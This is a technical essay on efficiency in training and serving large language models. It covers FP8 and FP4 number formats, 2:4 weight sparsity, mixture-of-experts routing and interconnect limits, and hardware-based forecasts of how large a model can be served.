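*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed two 8-bit formats: E4M3 for weights and activations (the outputs of layers), and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range. Some networks still have too wide a spread of values, so the software has to give each matrix its own scaling factor. Three-quarters of the way through training, a language model with 175 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 6.68 in FP8 and 6.65 in BF16. The FP8 run was simulated by rounding the inputs of each matrix multiplication to FP8 and then doing the arithmetic in 16 bits.

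FP8 training turned out to be harder in practice. If a whole matrix shares one scaling factor, a single very large value forces the software to scale down all the others, and the smallest ones lose precision or become zero. DeepSeek therefore used much finer scaling for DeepSeek-V3, with one factor for every 128 activations and one for every 128-by-128 block of weights. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) notes that earlier methods had gone no finer than one factor per row. It argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own kernels if those methods had been stable enough to save money.

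DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with FP8 mixed precision. DeepSeek compared this method with BF16 only on smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The FP8 models' loss, the error that training tries to reduce, stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 models' loss. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts that difference within the random variation between training runs.

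According to Zhao and colleagues, the tensor cores in DeepSeek's H800 GPUs add up FP8 products with only 13 fraction bits. These tensor cores also cannot apply scaling factors, so the kernels have to keep moving partial sums to the ordinary cores, which takes time. Blackwell's tensor cores read scaling factors directly.

DeepSeek also tried an 8-bit logarithmic format for data sent between chips. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, it was more accurate than either FP8 format. But in a small example of the hardware lottery, DeepSeek left it out because the H800 has no circuits for it and converting the numbers could have added 50 to 100% overhead to communication.

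### Training in 4 bits

The 4-bit format can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Suppose a block of numbers contains one value of 30 and many close to 1. To fit 30 into the format, the software divides every value in the block by 5, so the values near 1 become about 0.2 and round to zero. Small blocks reduce this error because an outlier affects only its own block.

Blackwell supports two versions of 4-bit floating point (FP4). MXFP4 has one scaling factor for every 32 values, and the factor must be a power of two. NVFP4 has one for every 16 values, stored in FP8, plus one for the whole matrix. Because FP8 factors aren't limited to powers of two, NVFP4 can use more of FP4's range, which goes up to 6. If the largest value in a block is 6.5, MXFP4 has to divide by 2 to fit it in that range, which gives 3.25 and leaves the two largest FP4 values, 4 and 6, unused.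 NVFP4 can divide by 1.125, which gives about 5.8. With the scaling factors included, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), by NVIDIA, describes four changes to training:

- About 15% of the layers with weight matrices, mostly the last ones, stay in higher precision. When all of them used 4 bits, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling.
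- Before some multiplications, a Hadamard transform mixes each group of 16 values to spread out any outlier. In a group of four, for example, the values 8, 0, 0, 0 become 4, 4, 4, 4. The software transforms both matrices, so their product stays the same.
- Weights share scaling factors in 16-by-16 blocks. Backpropagation uses the same matrix turned on its side, and square blocks give it the same rounded values.
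- Gradients round up or down at random. A gradient of 4.5 becomes 4 three-quarters of the time and 6 a quarter of the time, so the average is right. Ordinary rounding would always give 4, and such errors can build up over a long run.

Attention stays in 16 or 32 bits, and the master weights in 32.

The table below shows how much higher the loss was with 4-bit training. The Llama results are from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), and the Nemotron-H and Nemotron 3 Nano results are from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026). The largest run is from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

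| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 8 billion | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% to 6.53%, depending on the method |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion total, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| NVIDIA's 12B model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | under 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end |
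| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion total, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Short BF16 runs | under 0.4% on average |

This gap had little effect on most tasks. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the FP8 version scored 62.62%. The difference was larger on programming tasks, where the model scored 56.7% and the FP8 version scored 59.5%.

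The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is the least certain, because NVIDIA did not train a full BF16 version. At three points during training, it copied the model, trained the copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. This measures how quickly the loss improves after a switch to BF16. Training in BF16 for all 20 trillion tokens might have given a different result. The run also became unstable at one point, but switching to BF16 did not fix that, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the cause.

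Larger models may tolerate 4-bit formats better. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap of under 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion. This comparison covers only two models, and most of this evidence comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

Results from small experiments can also fail to hold at larger scale. Agrusa and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4 bits diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, although a similar method had worked for small models and short runs. The ranking of the methods they compared kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens. The Llama-8B experiments stopped at 160 billion, so their ranking might have changed in a longer run.

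The layers that stay in BF16 limit the gain in speed. On NVIDIA's GB200, NVFP4 arithmetic is four times as fast as BF16. If 15% of the arithmetic stays in BF16, the total is

1 / (0.15 + 0.85/4) ≈ 2.8 times as fast

FP8 throughout would be twice as fast as BF16, so 4-bit training gains about 40% over FP8, before counting attention.

Developers can also train in 16 bits and round the finished model, but the model can lose more accuracy this way. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 school-level maths problems. The model solved 60% in BF16, 55% in FP8 and 46% in NVFP4, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

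### The effect on model size

A terabyte of memory holds 0.5 trillion parameters at 16 bits, 1 trillion at 8 bits and 2 trillion at 4 bits, or about 1.8 trillion with NVFP4's scaling factors. During small-batch decode, the chip also reads each 4-bit weight in about a quarter of the time it takes to read a 16-bit weight. The same chips can therefore serve a model nearly four times as large at about the same speed.

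Low-precision formats save much less memory in training than in inference. NVIDIA's method keeps the master weights, their gradients and the optimizer's records in FP32. Together these take 16 bytes per parameter with a typical optimizer, which stores two numbers for each parameter. A working copy of the weights adds 2 bytes per parameter in BF16 or about 0.6 in NVFP4. Ignoring activations, a terabyte of memory is enough to train about 56 billion parameters with a BF16 working copy, or 60 billion with an NVFP4 one. DeepSeek saved some of this memory by storing the optimizer's records in BF16.

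Even for inference, smaller formats can save only so much memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 quadruples the number of parameters that fit in memory. At the growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, GPU memory takes about six and a half years to grow as much. Only two more halvings are possible below 4 bits, and the rounding errors would be far larger. For random numbers that follow a bell curve, Qin calculates an error of 0.6% with 8-bit integers, 11.7% with 4-bit integers and 27.4% with 3-bit integers. Scaling factors would also take up a larger share of memory, with NVFP4's extra half a bit making up a fifth of the total at 2 bits per value. Once formats stop shrinking, developers will need more memory to keep making models larger.

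### Skipping two of every four weights

NVIDIA's 2:4 sparsity requires at least two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero. If the weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7, the software keeps 0.9 and −0.7 and records that they were first and fourth. The tensor core uses these positions to pick the matching inputs and does two multiplications instead of four, so it is at most twice as fast.

Each position takes 2 bits, so the memory saved is less than half and shrinks as the format narrows:

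| Format | Bits per weight, dense | Bits per weight, 2:4 | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 9 | 44% |
| 8-bit | 8 | 5 | 38% |
| 4-bit | 4 | 3 | 25% |

In tests on three GPUs, Qin found that adding 2:4 sparsity to FP8 made large matrix multiplications 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. For a whole 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, the added sparsity sped up prefill by 27% and decode at a batch size of 64 by 16%.

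Deleting half of the weights does serious damage, however. Llama 3.1 8B in FP8 fell from solving 55% of the maths problems to 3%. Sparse-Llama, a version that other researchers had retrained on 13 billion tokens, solved 63%. Qin's own version, retrained on 1 billion tokens, had almost the same perplexity as Sparse-Llama but solved only 31%, so perplexity is a poor guide to whether such a model has recovered. In *SlideSparse*, Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 with the 2:4 pattern, and it averaged 15% on reasoning tests, compared with 54% for the dense model. The amount of retraining may explain why Sparse-Llama did so much better.

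A narrower number format is usually a better choice than 2:4 sparsity. In theory, 2:4 sparsity with 16-bit numbers and dense FP8 both double the speed of dense BF16. On the H100, the sparse version ran at 74% of the speed of FP8, and its errors were 5 to 16 times as large across the parts of a transformer. Rounding keeps an approximate value for every weight, whereas pruning discards half the weights, and storing the rest with more bits does not recover them. 2:4 sparsity is therefore most useful once a model already uses the narrowest format its chip supports.

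Blackwell complicates this because its 4-bit mode uses a different pattern, which keeps or drops weights in adjacent pairs. Converting Sparse-Llama to that pattern ruined the model. The 2:4 pattern is also awkward for training. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that backpropagation transposes the weight matrix, so the groups of four no longer line up with the order in which the chip reads them.

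### Why irregular zeros gain little

Pruning does less harm if the software can choose more freely which weights to remove. When Shao and colleagues removed only two of every eight weights, Qwen3 scored 51.6%, close to the dense model. But GPUs don't support this pattern, so they multiply by the zeros like any other number and save no time.

A kernel that skips zeros in arbitrary places has to look up the position of each remaining weight and fetch the matching input. Tensor cores cannot do this, and an H100's ordinary cores reach only about an eighth of the tensor cores' 16-bit speed. In a compute-bound layer, about seven-eighths of the weights would have to be zero to match the speed of dense computation on tensor cores, without counting the time for lookups. Irregular zeros could save some memory traffic during decode, but storing the positions offsets part of the saving.

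Software can sometimes rearrange the zeros to suit the chip. Shao and colleagues turn each group of eight weights, at most six of them nonzero, into three overlapping groups of four that each fit the 2:4 pattern. The chip then processes 1.5 times as many positions (12 instead of 8) at up to twice the speed, so the maximum speedup is 2/1.5, or about 1.33 times. Qwen2.5-7B reached that limit in their tests.

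Developers have used narrow number formats in much larger models than those in which they have used weight sparsity. DeepSeek and NVIDIA have trained models with hundreds of billions of parameters in 8 and 4 bits, while Sparse-Llama, which uses weight sparsity, has 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA still builds circuits for 2:4 sparsity into its GPUs, but in 2026 the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, removed support for the pattern because so few people used it. Large models more often save arithmetic by skipping whole blocks of weights, as mixture-of-experts models do, so the tensor cores still multiply ordinary dense matrices.

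## Mixture-of-experts models and fast links between chips

A mixture-of-experts model can store hundreds of billions of parameters but use only a small part of them for each token. The whole model is too big for one chip, so chips have to send tokens to each other in nearly every layer. The speed of the links between chips limits how fast the model runs, and developers have changed their models to suit those links.

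### How a router chooses experts

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward block, a few large weight matrices that process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. In DeepSeek-V3, a token passes through them in four steps:

1. The router, a small weight matrix, turns the token's vector into one score for each of the layer's 256 experts.
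2. The software picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight process the token, and so does a shared expert that processes every token.
4. The layer adds up the outputs, weighting each of the eight by its score.

Without correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) adapts a remedy that DeepSeek uses. The software adds a bias to each expert's score before picking experts, and after every training step it raises the bias of experts that received too few tokens. The weights in step 4 do not include the bias.

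DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Zhao and colleagues report that training it takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 needs about a tenth of the computation even though it stores 1.7 times as many parameters. The 6N rule, which estimates six FLOP per active parameter for each token, gives 222 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Most of the remaining FLOP come from comparing queries with keys in attention, which the rule leaves out.

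Nearly all the parameters of such a model are in its experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts and a shared one. An expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072:

385 × 61 × 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 1.55 trillion

The model has 1.6 trillion parameters. Each token uses 49 billion of them, including 28 billion in the seven experts it uses in each layer. Doubling the number of experts would nearly double the size of the model but barely change the arithmetic per token.

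### Why these models run on many chips

When a chip serves one user, it reads only the experts used for the current token, so mixture-of-experts models suit personal computers with enough memory. Zhao and colleagues report that a PC can run DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion parameters but only 21 billion active per token, at nearly 20 tokens per second, while dense models of similar ability run at fewer than ten.

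This advantage disappears in a batch, because different tokens need different experts. If tokens chose among DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts at random, 32 tokens would use 64% of the experts in a layer and 100 tokens would use 96%. With 100 tokens, the chips would read almost the entire model, but each expert would process only about three tokens.

To keep the arithmetic units busy, the batch has to grow in proportion to the sparsity. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* gives the rule:

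batch needed = batch needed by a dense model / share of experts active

An H800 running a dense model with 8-bit weights needs a batch of about 300 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. DeepSeek-V3 uses 9 of about 256 experts for each token, so it needs a batch of roughly 8,400. During decode, each request contributes one token at a time, so a batch that size requires 8,400 simultaneous requests. With 8,192 tokens of context each, their caches would take up 4.8 terabytes even with latent attention, and the weights would take up another 0.7. Together they would fill the memory of about 70 H800s.

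The usual way to spread the work is expert parallelism. Each GPU runs attention for its own requests and stores a few of the experts. After the router chooses experts for each token, the GPU sends the token's vector to the GPUs that hold them, a step called dispatch. Those GPUs process the tokens and send the results back, a step called combine. Engineers call this all-to-all communication because any GPU may need to send tokens to any other.

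DeepSeek's published setup uses 320 GPUs for one decoding instance of DeepSeek-V3. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 128 H200 GPUs. Spreading the experts this widely gives each GPU fewer weights to read. But each GPU still has to send just as many vectors for its own tokens, and a layer can't finish until its busiest expert does. To even out the load, DeepSeek stores extra copies of heavily used experts, which takes more memory.

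### How link speed limits the speed of generation

Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could generate text if the network were the only limit. Each GPU has 32 tokens and sends each one to nine experts. A token's vector has about 7,000 numbers, which travel as one byte each on the way out and two bytes each on the way back:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ≈ 6 million bytes

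The GPUs use InfiniBand, a network for connecting servers, which carries 50 billion bytes per second (GB/s) per GPU. At that rate, moving the data takes 121 microseconds.

DeepSeek runs two such batches at a time, so that one can use the network while the other uses the arithmetic units. This keeps the network constantly busy, and each layer takes 2 × 121 = 242 microseconds. The table compares this with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs whose links carry 900 GB/s in each direction.

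| | 50 GB/s links | 900 GB/s links |
|---|---|---|
| One batch, one layer | 121 microseconds | 6.7 microseconds |
| Two batches, one layer | 242 microseconds | 13.4 microseconds |
| Two batches, 61 layers | 14.8 milliseconds | 0.82 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second for each user | 67 | about 1,200 |

These are upper limits. The calculation assumes that:

- each GPU holds a single expert
- the links run at full speed, with no delay in starting a transfer
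- computation never takes longer than communication
- each step produces one token per user

In practice, DeepSeek gets about 40 GB/s from its 50 GB/s links, which would reduce generation speed from 67 to 54 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues report that with multi-token prediction, DeepSeek-V3 predicts the second token correctly 80 to 90% of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

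The figure of 1,200 depends heavily on the assumptions about computation. A rack has only 72 GPUs for 256 experts, so each GPU would hold three or four. At about 44 million parameters per expert and one byte per parameter, reading them takes around 20 microseconds with the GB200's memory bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second. Reading the caches of 32 requests with 8,192 tokens of context takes another 38 microseconds. Both are much longer than the 6.7 microseconds of communication, and together they limit each user to about 140 tokens per second. Fast links would still roughly double the speed in this example, but memory bandwidth would then be the bottleneck again. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that attention usually dominates with long contexts, and that nobody has tested the 1,200 figure.

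### From eight-GPU servers to racks and pods

A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators joined by links fast enough for them to work almost as one chip. Outside the domain, data travels over the slower network that connects servers. For years, the domain in an NVIDIA system was a server with eight GPUs. In DeepSeek's H800 servers, NVLink connects the GPUs at 200 GB/s in each direction, of which about 160 GB/s is usable. That is four times the speed of the network outside. The H800's NVLink is slower than the H100's because of US export rules.

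The size of the domain matters most for expert parallelism. Sarkar and colleagues measured training speed on servers with eight B200 GPUs and found that spreading experts over more GPUs sped up training within a server but slowed it once the experts spanned more than one server. The GB200 NVL72 extended the domain to 72 GPUs. Its switches let any GPU send data to any other at full speed, so a large model's experts can be spread across the rack without using the slower network.

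Google's TPUs have had much larger domains for longer. A TPU v4 pod joins 4,096 chips, a v5p pod 8,960 and an Ironwood pod, from 2025, 9,216. But each chip connects directly only to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others. In a cube with 16 chips on each side, whose edges wrap around, a message to a random chip crosses 12 links on average. Each chip has six links, so in all-to-all communication it can send its own data at only half the speed of one link. With four chips on each side, the average is three links and the speed is four times as high. The number of chips that can usefully share a layer's experts is therefore smaller than the number in a pod, although a full pod suits training methods in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours.

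### Designing models around the links

DeepSeek changed DeepSeek-V3's router to suit the H800's slow network. It split the 256 experts into eight groups of 32 and put each group on its own server. If several of a token's experts are on the same server, the token crosses the network once, and NVLink passes it on to the right GPUs. The traffic therefore depends on how many servers a token is sent to. Each token uses eight experts, which would be on 5.3 servers on average if chosen at random, and on eight at worst. DeepSeek's rule limits each token to experts on at most four servers, which cuts the average traffic by roughly a quarter or more and the worst case by half.

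The rule has two drawbacks. The router sometimes has to pass over a better expert because it is on a fifth server, and *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* points out that how much this harms the model has not been well studied. Forwarding tokens also takes up to 20 of the H800's 132 multiprocessors during training, according to Zhao and colleagues.

StepFun argues that DeepSeek-V3 is simply too sparse for the H800. A sparser model needs a bigger batch, and a bigger batch means more data to send. StepFun allows 50 milliseconds per token, a third of it for communication, and derives the smallest share of experts that a model should use:

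minimum share = vector length × layers × (peak FLOP/s / memory bandwidth) / (server's network speed × 11.1 milliseconds)

For a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, this gives 5.8% on an H800, 3.4% on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 0.7% on an H20, which has much less arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek-V3 uses 3.5%. StepFun estimates that it could have used 14 experts per token instead of eight and cost little more to run. StepFun's own model, Step-3, uses about 8%, and StepFun reports that it generates 4,039 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 2,324 for DeepSeek-V3. Step-3 also has cheaper attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

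The minimum share of experts a model can use is inversely proportional to network speed. With 900 GB/s per GPU instead of 50, the same formula would allow a model on H800s to use only 0.3% of its experts, less than one in 256. StepFun's argument therefore applies to the networks of 2025 and would not rule out sparser models on a rack like the NVL72.

Most developers did not follow StepFun:

| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Sparsity ratio | Routed experts per token |
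|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3 | 316 | 38 | 8 | |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 22 | 11 | 8 of 128 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 18 | 8 of 256 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 | 31 | 8 of 384 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 6 of 384 |

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 dropped the limit on the number of servers. DeepSeek instead wrote a kernel that splits the experts into small groups, called waves. While one wave computes, the next wave's tokens arrive and the previous wave's results are sent out. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as running the steps separately, and up to 1.96 times as fast with small batches.

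Communication can hide behind computation only if the experts do enough arithmetic per byte sent. An expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs 6 FLOP for every pair of one number in the token's vector and one unit of the expert's width, while each number in the vector takes 3 bytes to send there and back:

FLOP per byte sent = 6 × vector length × expert width / (3 × vector length) = 2 × expert width

With a width of 3,072, this comes to 6,144 FLOP per byte. A GB200 can perform about 5,600 8-bit FLOP in the time it takes to send a byte over NVLink, so its links are just fast enough. An H800 sending data over a 50 GB/s network can perform about 40,000 FLOP in the time it takes to send a byte, so at peak speed it would spend most of its time waiting. *DeepSeek-V4* advises chip makers to aim for this balance between computation and bandwidth, since additional bandwidth brings little benefit.

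The formula also shows that wide experts need less communication per unit of computation than narrow ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts are one and a half times as wide as DeepSeek-V3's, and it uses six per token instead of eight. Qwen3 235B's experts are only 1,536 wide. In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) calculate that on GB200s with 4-bit arithmetic, moving that model's tokens takes nine times as long as processing them. They seem to count only one of the three matrices in each expert, and counting all three lowers the ratio to about three. Even at that ratio, the GPUs' arithmetic units would be idle most of the time unless they had other work.

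Elango and colleagues at NVIDIA propose sending smaller vectors. One weight matrix compresses each token's vector before dispatch, and another expands the combined result. If the vector becomes a quarter as long, the traffic and the size of each expert both fall to a quarter. The designer can then have four times as many experts and use four times as many per token, while total traffic and total expert size stay about the same. This gives the router far more combinations of experts to choose from. Even doubling both numbers, from 8 of 128 to 16 of 256, raises the count from 1.4 trillion to 10^25.

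In tests on models with up to 95 billion parameters, this design was more accurate than standard designs with the same computation and number of parameters. The vector can be shortened only so far before it loses information the experts need. NVIDIA has used the design in two large models, including the one described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

### What extra experts buy

Adding experts makes a model more accurate for the same training compute, but doubling the number of experts helps less than doubling the size of a dense model. In 2022, Clark and colleagues published the first broad scaling laws for these models in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. In their experiments, a model with 370 million active parameters and 64 experts did about as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters. They predicted that the advantage would shrink as models grew. But they gave every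 expert the full width of a normal feed-forward block and trained models of all sizes on the same amount of text, which held back the larger ones.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found the opposite trend. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured how much more compute a dense model needed to reach the same loss. This factor grew as the share of active experts fell and as the training budget rose. To test their formula, they trained a model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters that was trained on the same text using over seven times as much compute. However, the sparse model needs more memory because it stores almost three times as many parameters.

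It is unclear whether the advantage keeps growing. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law, not its exponents. Under those conditions, the saving would be roughly the same multiple at any budget. Tian and colleagues' models are too small to show what happens in the largest training runs.

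Mixture-of-experts models also change the best balance between model size and training data. According to Tian and colleagues' formulas, the best mixture-of-experts model for 10^22 FLOP of training compute does 44% less computation per token than the best dense model and trains on 1.8 times as much text. Developers with limited text therefore benefit less from the mixture-of-experts design.

Moonshot's results illustrate the diminishing returns. The company used its own scaling experiments to choose Kimi K2's design, which the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* calls "ultra-sparse". According to *kimi K2*, a summary of that report, a model that uses one in 48 of its experts needs 1.69 times less compute than one that uses one in eight to reach the same performance. Six times as many experts thus saved 41% of the training compute, or about 18% for each doubling. According to an explanation on Kimi's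 website, going from 256 experts to 384 leaves prefill about as fast, but the chips have to read 1.5 times as many expert weights during decode.

The benefit also depends on the task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites earlier findings that extra experts improve memorisation more than reasoning. This fits the models' design, in which extra experts add room to store facts but no computation per token. Average loss on ordinary text could therefore overstate how much sparsity helps with mathematics or programming.

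Most scaling laws account for the number of FLOP but not how long a cluster takes to perform them. Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon accounted for both by fitting a scaling law to about 150 training runs and modeling training speed from measurements on B200 servers. For a fixed number of FLOP, the predicted loss fell as models became sparser, up to the sparsest in their data. On 512 GPUs, however, the sparsest model they compared took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse. Making the experts narrower also lowered the predicted loss, but the model with the narrowest experts took 2.66 times as long per FLOP as the one with the widest.

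They then fixed the number of GPUs and days instead of FLOP, and found an optimal sparsity. For clusters of 128 to 1,024 GPUs, the best model left 91.5 to 96.3% of its parameters inactive for each token, a sparsity ratio of 12 to 27. The best ratio did not rise steadily with the budget. DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 18 falls within this range, while Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are slightly above it.

Four real training runs gave this some support. For most of training, a model with 126 billion parameters and narrow experts learned faster per FLOP than one with 250 billion parameters and wider experts. Measured by GPU time, the larger model pulled ahead much earlier because it used the GPUs more efficiently. The differences were small, and four runs are too few to locate an optimum.

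The range depends on a long extrapolation, since one of the searches covered training runs about 150 times larger than any used to fit the scaling law. The range is also specific to servers with eight GPUs. In the search over the larger runs, the best model used only 12% of the GPUs' peak speed, partly because its experts had to exchange tokens. Larger scale-up domains would make this exchange faster, so the best models for a 72-GPU rack are probably sparser.

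## Why hardware trends can favour larger models

A provider pays for the chips that hold a model whether one person uses it or a thousand. Batching spreads that cost over many users, and bigger racks connect more memory with fast links. Both make it cheaper to serve a very large model, at least for companies with enough customers.

### One user or a hundred

Suppose a dense model has 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The weights take up 1.6 terabytes (TB), exactly the memory of 20 H100s. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the 20 chips. In round figures, each chip performs 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and reads 3 × 10^12 bytes per second. Producing one token takes:

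arithmetic time = (2 × 1.6 × 10^12) / (20 × 3 × 10^15) ≈ 0.05 milliseconds

reading time = (1.6 × 10^12) / (20 × 3 × 10^12) ≈ 27 milliseconds

With one user, the arithmetic units are busy only 0.2% of the time. The figure of 3 × 10^15 is higher than the H100's speed for ordinary matrices, at which the share would be 0.3%. With 100 users, the chips still read the weights once per step but do 100 times as much arithmetic, which takes about 5 milliseconds. Utilisation rises to 20%, and each user still gets a token every 27 milliseconds.

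The effect on cost is just as large. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 20 chips cost $40 an hour however many people use them:

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second, all users | Utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 0.2% | $300 |
| 100 | 3,700 | 20% | $3 |
| 500 | 19,000 | about 100% | $0.60 |

Real costs are higher because the weights fill the memory of all 20 chips, so a provider needs more chips to hold the KV caches. Reading the caches and exchanging data between chips also take time. But these corrections are small compared with a 500-fold difference in cost.

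A batch of 500 requires 500 people to be waiting for text at once. If a typical customer spends ten minutes a day waiting, and usage is spread evenly around the clock, the service needs about 72,000 daily users. A popular chatbot can easily reach that number, but a small company with its own private model can't. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that OpenAI regularly ran batches of more than 4,000 on clusters of 128 GPUs. Even then, each expert in the model received only about 500 tokens at a time.

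Batching makes small models cheaper too. A dense model with 8 billion parameters needs a two-hundredth as much arithmetic and reading as the large model, so its cost per token is lower by about the same factor at any batch size. But the cost of entry differs. Someone who runs the small model alone wastes most of one GPU, which many people can afford, while someone who runs the large model alone wastes most of 20. Batching therefore helps most with models that are too big for individuals to run, and it concentrates them with providers that have many customers.

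Mixture-of-experts models benefit further. Once a batch is big enough to use every expert, the cost of generating a token depends mainly on the active parameters and the KV cache. Inactive parameters still take up memory and reading time, but the whole batch shares both. A provider with enough users can keep adding experts at little extra cost per token, until the model no longer fits in memory or each step takes too long.

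### How many parameters fit within a speed limit

In 2026 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and forecasting, used this reasoning to estimate the sizes of the largest models from 2023 to 2031. He began with the largest model that a provider could serve at a speed users would accept.

The time it takes to read a full stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) determines the speed of decode. A stack on NVIDIA's GB200 holds 24 GB and delivers about 1 TB per second, so reading it takes about 24 milliseconds. Adding more stacks does not change this time, because they add capacity and bandwidth in the same proportion.

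A model too big for one rack can run on several in a chain, with each rack holding some of the layers. Call the number of racks N and the time to read all of a rack's memory T. Nesov assumes that half of the memory holds weights and half holds caches. At each rack, a request waits while the chips read all the weights there, which takes T/2. It also waits while they read the caches of the requests currently at that rack. The other requests are elsewhere in the chain, so this is only 1/N of the caches and takes T/2N. For the whole chain:

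time per pass = N × (T/2 + T/2N) = (N + 1) × T/2

Nesov's target is 80 tokens per second for each user, or 12.5 milliseconds per token. He assumes that multi-token prediction or a similar method yields three tokens per pass, so each pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. N + 1 can therefore be at most 75 milliseconds divided by T. For the GB200 that is 75/24, or 3.1, so the chain can have at most two racks.

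With 4-bit weights, each byte holds two parameters. Since weights get half of the memory, the maximum number of parameters equals the total number of bytes in the chain. Two GB200 racks have about 27 TB of memory, so they can serve 27 trillion parameters. The same steps give a ceiling for each of NVIDIA's systems, which Nesov dates to the year when enough of them should be running:

| System | Year | Memory (TB) | Time to read it (ms) | Longest chain | Ceiling (trillion parameters) |
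|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 0.64 | 20 | 2 | 1.3 |
| H200 server | 2024 | 1.1 | 30 | 1 | 1.1 |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 14 | 24 | 2 | 27 |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 20 | 36 | 1 | 20 |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 20 | 13 | 4 | 83 |
| Rubin Ultra in a Kyber rack | 2028 | 110 | 12–13 | 4 | 442 |
| Feynman, first year, eight Kyber racks | 2029 | 590 | 16 | 3 | 1,700 |
| Feynman, second year, eight Kyber racks | 2030 | 740 | 14 | 4 | 2,900 |

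Kyber is a planned rack with 144 GPUs, twice as many as the current one. Feynman is the generation of chips after Rubin, and its specifications are Nesov's guesses.

The GB300's ceiling is lower than the GB200's even though it has 50% more memory. The reason becomes clear if N is replaced by 75/T − 1. Ignoring the rounding to whole racks, the formula becomes

ceiling ≈ 75 milliseconds × memory bandwidth of one rack − memory of one rack

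The ceiling on model size depends mainly on how fast a rack can read its memory. Extra capacity only reduces the number of racks needed to hold the same model. Some chip designers are considering shorter memory stacks because of the HBM shortage, but these would not lower the ceiling. A Rubin rack with 8-die stacks instead of 12-die ones would hold a third less, but reading all its memory would take only 9 milliseconds, and a chain of seven such racks could serve about 97 trillion parameters.

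The ceiling can rise quickly even while the bandwidth of a single chip improves slowly, because more chips can be joined together. An H100 server reads about 27 TB per second in total, and a Rubin rack about 1,600, or 60 times as much. Each GPU contributes less than a sevenfold gain, and the rest comes from joining 72 GPUs instead of eight.

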